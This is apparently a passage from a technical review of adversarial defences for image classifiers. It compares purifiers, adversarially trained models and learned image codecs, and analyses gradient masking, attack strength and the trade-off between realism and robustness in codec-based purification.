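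Running the attack for longer doesn't help show whether the defence is robust. Going from 20 to 200 steps lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, but clean accuracy on the smaller sample was also 1.1 points lower. The attack had evidently stopped making progress, which would happen if the defence were robust or if the gradient pointed the wrong way.

Hoang and colleagues used BPDA because they considered the projections and repeated updates hard to differentiate. But these operations have derivatives almost everywhere, and checkpointing keeps the memory manageable over 232 levels. Du and colleagues differentiated through an energy-based purifier with 1,500 steps this way, and it lost most of the accuracy it had kept under BPDA. PurSAMERE also moves an image repeatedly along the gradient of a learned function, so it needs the same test. Fixing the noise removes one source of gradient masking, but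 the long chain of updates can also mask gradients.

### The best adversarially trained classifiers in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) examined every adversarially trained model on the RobustBench leaderboard. The most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack. It is a large network, WideResNet-94-16, modified with *MeanSparse* (2024). After adversarial training, MeanSparse adds a step before every activation function to block small variations of a feature around its average value. This step could flatten some gradients, but AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which provides a partial check because it doesn't use gradients. None of the 98 models is newer than 2024, so stronger ones may exist outside the leaderboard.

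| Defence | Clean | Attacked | Purifier included in attack | Gradient | Random draws per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAEP | 92.30% | 88.73% | no | classifier only | none |
| PurSAMERE | 84.6% | 67.9% | yes | identity | none needed |
| AMRM-Pure, best version | 93.11% | 62.13% | yes | described as exact | 20 |
| MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.28% | has no purifier | exact, plus Square Attack | none needed |

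*AMRM-Pure* reports that its best version scores 75.83% under AutoAttack, against 60.73% to 63.35% for three adversarially trained classifiers from 2021 to 2023. But the paper warns that AutoAttack tends to overestimate diffusion-based defences, and its own stronger attack lowers the score to 62.13%. That is about level with the three older classifiers and 13 points below the best classifier on the leaderboard. The leaderboard's best classifier is much larger than the one used with AMRM-Pure, so size may explain part of the gap. However, AMRM-Pure takes about 30 seconds to process 32 small images on a data-centre graphics card.

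Purifiers are often recommended because they reduce clean accuracy less than adversarial training does. Bunzel finds that the 98 robust models average 87.49% on clean images, about 8 points below ordinary networks of the same or similar design. The best robust model is 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier of any design, which scores 99.5%. AMRM-Pure lowers its classifier's clean accuracy from 96.75% to 93.11%, a smaller drop than the average for adversarial training. However, the top adversarially trained models on the leaderboard now have about the same clean accuracy as AMRM-Pure and are more robust.

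Bartoldson and colleagues predict that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90% robust accuracy, roughly what people achieve on the same attacked images. They estimate that matching people by scaling alone would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors, even with unlimited training images.

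## Learned image compression as a purifier

AMRM-Pure takes about a second to purify one small image, while a learned image codec, which compresses an image into a file and restores it, can process a larger photograph in about 15 milliseconds. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found that codecs with realistic reconstructions were harder to attack than codecs with blurry ones, and they argue that realism itself is the reason. Realism seems to help, but the protection is modest. With their most thoroughly tested codec, classification accuracy was 62% on clean ImageNet photographs and 19% under a long attack at 4/255.

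### An autoencoder that writes a file

Theis, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Lossy Image Compression with Compressive Autoencoders*, describe the basic design, an autoencoder that rounds each latent value to a whole number before decoding. With $\hat z=[\mathrm{Enc}(x)]$ for the rounded code, training minimises

$$-\log_2 Q(\hat z)+\lambda\,d\big(x,\mathrm{Dec}(\hat z)\big).$$

$Q$ is a learned probability for each code, and the left-hand term is the number of bits needed to store that code. For example, a code with a probability of 1/1024 takes 10 bits. The other term is the distortion, usually the squared reconstruction error. If random noise between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ replaces the rounding, the whole expression becomes the training objective of a VAE with a particular kind of encoder noise.

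A defender who uses the codec as a purifier does not need the compressed file and only hopes that the codec has not encoded the perturbation. Rounding can remove a small change completely, since a latent value that moves from 2.3 to 2.4 still rounds to 2. But a move from 2.45 to 2.55 changes the rounded value from 2 to 3, so rounding can also magnify a change.

Rounding also blocks gradients, because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Codec designers had to solve this problem before they could train their models. Theis and colleagues round as usual in the forward pass and treat the derivative as 1 in the backward pass, which is BPDA applied only to the rounding step, with the identity as the substitute. *Channel-wise Autoregressive Entropy Models for Learned Image Compression* (2020) combines this method with random noise. An attacker can reuse either method, though *Soft then Hard*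 (2021) points out that the substitute gradient is biased.

In *Transferable Learned Image Compression-Resistant Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), Sui, Li and colleagues used a differentiable stand-in for rounding to attack a CIFAR-10 classifier behind a codec trained only for low distortion. The classifier's accuracy without the codec was 91.25%. PGD with a budget of 16/255 reduced the accuracy of the codec and classifier together to 18.75% at the codec's lowest quality setting and 5.53% at its highest.

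### Realism and fidelity

Fidelity is how close each reconstruction is to its own input, and realism is how closely the reconstructions as a group match the distribution of natural images. Suppose a pixel in a patch of grass is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and the code doesn't record which. A decoder trained for low squared error outputs grey, with an error of 0.25. A realistic decoder outputs black or white equally often, and if its choice is unrelated to the original, the average error is 0.5. *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (Blau and Michaeli, 2019) shows that requiring high realism generally means either lower fidelity or more bits.

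Perfect realism doesn't guarantee that a codec reconstructs any particular image correctly. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) notes that realism, as usually defined, is a property of the ensemble of images, not of an individual image. A codec that replaced every cat with a dog and vice versa would have perfect realism if the two were equally common.

Some codecs let the user choose how realistic the decoded image should look. *Multi-Realism Image Compression with a Conditional Generator* (Agustsson, Minnen and colleagues, 2022) introduces MRIC, which adds a realism weight $\beta$ to the training loss and also gives $\beta$ to the decoder. The realism part of the loss includes a discriminator, as in a GAN. The receiver can then decode one file either as a blurry image close to the original or as a sharper one with invented detail.

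### High and low realism under attack

Räber and colleagues tested six codecs on ImageNet, placing them in front of two classifiers, a ResNet-50 and an attention-based vision transformer. JPEG, Hyperprior and ELIC are designed for low distortion, and HiFiC is designed for realism. MRIC and a similar codec, CRDR, can be used for either. None of the codecs adds random noise at test time, so the attacks did not need EOT.

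The main attack was ten-step PGD, using the gradients that the learned codecs' software provides and, for JPEG, those of a smooth approximation. Three adaptive attacks replaced the codec's gradient, one with that of the identity function, one with that of a network trained to imitate the codec, and one with that of the same codec at a different realism setting. A fourth tried only to distort the reconstruction. The table gives the ResNet-50's lowest accuracy under any of these attacks. MRIC was tested only with PGD and the attack that changes the realism setting.

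| Codec | Realism | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | low | 70.30% | 5.19% | 0.24% |
| Hyperprior | low | 78.73% | 0.98% | 0.02% |
| ELIC | low | 60.03% | 16.43% | 4.98% |
| HiFiC | high | 61.53% | 11.83% | 6.65% |
| MRIC | low | 52.80% | 26.68% | 12.20% |
| MRIC | high | 63.06% | 39.00% | 21.10% |
| CRDR | low | 46.02% | 16.30% | 8.60% |
| CRDR | high | 61.72% | 34.50% | 21.18% |

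MRIC and CRDR provide the best evidence because only the realism setting changes within each pair. Hyperprior and HiFiC make a poorer pair. Hyperprior's clean accuracy is close to the 80.64% measured without compression, so it probably removed little from the images and therefore little of the perturbation.

Ten steps were too few, as a longer attack on CRDR showed with 5,000 of the images.

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
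|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% |

At 4/255, the gap between the two settings shrinks from 20 points to under 12. Part of the remaining gap comes from the difference in clean accuracy. Of the images each version classified correctly before the attack, the high-realism version still classifies 31% correctly and the low-realism version 17%. The high-realism version is therefore more robust under this attack, but its advantage is smaller than in the ten-step results.

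Räber and colleagues also compare CRDR's 35.88% accuracy under a ten-step attack with the 42.15% that Lee and Kim measured for a diffusion purifier, and call the two comparable. The longer attack on CRDR makes that doubtful, because it left CRDR with 8.86% accuracy, while a diffusion purifier kept about 20% in Räber and colleagues' own test with 100 steps at 8/255. However, that test used only 64 images.

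The codec also lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained classifiers. Eleven of these scored between 58.0% and 70.7% at 4/255 without the codec, and CRDR with high realism reduced each score by 4 to 6 points.

### Does realism hide the gradients?

A white-box attack can make a codec look much more robust than it is. PGD using Hyperprior's own gradients left accuracy at about 79%, and the attack was equally effective when random noise replaced those gradients. Using gradients from the imitation network reduced accuracy to 0.98%.

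Räber and colleagues argue that CRDR's realism makes it genuinely robust. In one of several checks, they raised the attack budget to 16/255 and used 400 steps. Accuracy fell to 1.30%, so the gradients are clearly useful to the attack. But a large budget can make up for a poor gradient, so the attack may still miss adversarial examples at 4/255.

The standard deviation of the loss surface around attacked images, a measure of how jagged it is, was 0.054 for the classifier alone, 0.334 with low-realism CRDR and 0.316 with high-realism CRDR. Either version of CRDR makes the surface about six times as variable, but higher realism doesn't seem to make it rougher.

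The attack that changes the realism setting gives some evidence of gradient masking. Against the high-realism defence at 8/255, PGD left 24.32% accuracy using the defence's own gradients and 21.18% using gradients from the same codec at a lower realism setting. The defence's own gradients should have worked at least as well, and for the low-realism version they worked best. High realism seems to make the gradients slightly worse, but a difference of about three points can't account for the whole gap.

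Another apparent sign of gradient masking may result from unequal numbers of attack steps. At a budget of 16/255, attacking through the imitation network reduced high-realism CRDR's accuracy to 7.98%, while attacking with CRDR's own gradients reduced it to 13.93%. Räber and colleagues suggest that masking increases at large budgets. However, they list 100 steps for the imitation attack and ten for the other. With 100 steps, the attack using CRDR's own gradients reduced accuracy to 2.54%.

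The same group had earlier mistaken gradient masking for robustness. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) reported that compressing an image several times in a row strengthened the defence. In the later tests, 50 rounds of JPEG kept 67.92% accuracy at 8/255 when the attacker computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but only 7.10% when the attacker used the gradient of a single round.

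### Is realism the reason?

Räber and colleagues suggest that realism helps because it keeps the reconstruction close to the photographs the classifier was trained on, and because the invented detail may cover the perturbation.

MRIC can help separate these explanations. Both of its settings decode the same file, so the encoder removes the same amount of the perturbation. The difference must come from the decoder and how the classifier responds to its output. One test would be to retrain the classifier on low-realism reconstructions. If the gap closed, the classifier's unfamiliarity with blurry images would be the main cause, and realism would have no special protective effect.

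Comparisons between codecs are also evidence against realism as the main factor. ELIC did better than HiFiC at 4/255, although Räber and colleagues write that the low-realism codecs consistently did worse. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* compared the two at nearly the same file size, 0.14 and 0.15 bits per pixel, on ten easy ImageNet classes. Under a white-box attack at 4/255, accuracy was 54% with ELIC and 38% with HiFiC on the ResNet-50, and 50% and 26% on the vision transformer. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the codecs differ in design and ELIC's gradients may be less useful to an attacker. But realism evidently isn't enough to make one codec more robust than another.

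There is also a theoretical reason to expect the opposite effect. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2023), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, study programs that restore a degraded image and always give the same output for the same input. They prove that

$$\mathrm{Lip}\ \ge\ \frac{m_1}{\sqrt{W}}-m_2 .$$

$\mathrm{Lip}$ is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. $W$ measures how far the pairs of degraded and restored images are from pairs of degraded and natural images, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are positive constants. As the restorations become more realistic and more consistent with their inputs, $W$ shrinks and the required Lipschitz constant grows without limit.

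The grass pixel shows why, because a decoder without randomness can make it black and white equally often only if small, irrelevant differences in the input determine its colour. In experiments on enlarging low-resolution images, Ohayon and colleagues found that programs with a smaller $W$ were easier to disturb.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a codec, because a codec rounds its codes to discrete values. It also concerns any change in the picture, while a classifier responds mainly to changes that affect the class. A realistic decoder could therefore redraw the grass after an attack and still show the same dog. Räber and colleagues saw something like this when attacks on the high-realism codec changed the invented texture but left the images looking realistic. Whether the class is equally stable depends on the codec, and the theorem gives no reason to assume that realism makes it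 stable.

### What a stronger attack would have to show

To undermine the realism hypothesis, an attack would have to reduce the robustness of high-realism CRDR to that of the low-realism version at a small budget such as 4/255, after adjusting for their different clean accuracy. A better attack that lowered the robustness of both but left the gap between them would strengthen the hypothesis. There are several obvious options to try, since nearly all the existing attacks use cross-entropy and a fixed step size, and none combines 400 steps with gradients from a lower realism setting. An attack that queries the defence without using gradients would be another useful check.

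Step size may matter more for codecs than for classifiers. In *Control Your View*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to make four codecs reconstruct a completely different photograph chosen by the attacker. Ordinary PGD failed because a codec normally returns something close to its input, so following the gradient only blends in a faint copy of the target. The attack needs large steps to find the narrow regions where the codec amplifies changes, then small steps to settle inside one. Halving the step size after each fifth of the run was enough to make the attack work.

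This attack has a far more demanding goal than causing a wrong label. It used budgets of 0.06 to 0.10, or about 15/255 to 26/255, and up to 40,000 steps. At the largest budget, the reconstructions typically differed from the target by 18/255 to 31/255 per value. Liang and colleagues did not test CRDR, MRIC or HiFiC, and no one seems to have published a later attack on those codecs as purifiers. But their result is a good reason to repeat the CRDR evaluation with a decreasing step size.

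On the three codecs that finished encoding the attacked images, the attack also made the compressed files 6 to 24 times as large as those of clean images. A purifier could reject images that need unusually many bits, though an attacker who knew about this check could add a penalty for file size to the loss.

A codec also can't remove a perturbation added after it compresses the image. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*. On CIFAR-100, a one-step attack reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 23.4% on ordinary images and 8.5% on images already compressed with JPEG.

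### A convincing picture of the wrong thing

Codecs that produce realistic images make mistakes that are hard to see, even without an attacker. In *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, Hofer and Böhme (2024) inspected 552 compressed images from five learned codecs and found that every codec changed the meaning of some images. HiFiC turned the number 2264-7668 into 2254-7664, with every digit clearly legible. JPEG at the same file size made the number hard to read, so a viewer could at least tell not to trust it. HiFiC also removed people from a park, and a diffusion-based codec replaced the arrows in a traffic light with round lights, which changes who may drive.

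Most of these errors affected small details, and photographs of one large object against a plain background suffered less. Accidental errors may therefore rarely mislead a classifier that only has to name the main object, but an attacker can aim for larger ones. In *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, Madden, Dorje and Li (2025) altered images with different content until they compressed to the same file. The decoder must then return the same picture for both, so at least one reconstruction is wrong, even if it looks natural.

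This weakens visual inspection as a check on the defence. If an attack moves the code of a cat image to that of a dog, a realistic decoder can produce a sharp dog that matches the wrong label. A blurred or distorted dog would be more likely to raise suspicion. Räber and colleagues did not measure how often the reconstructions of successful attacks look like the wrong class, and a few printed examples could not show this, for the same reasons that applied to Yang and colleagues' grids.

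Agustsson and colleagues designed MRIC partly to address the worry about misleading detail. A user can decode the same file at low realism to see roughly which details the decoder invented, which helps with a changed digit or texture. But if the attack has changed the code itself, both versions show the wrong object, and a person has to compare them with the original input to notice.
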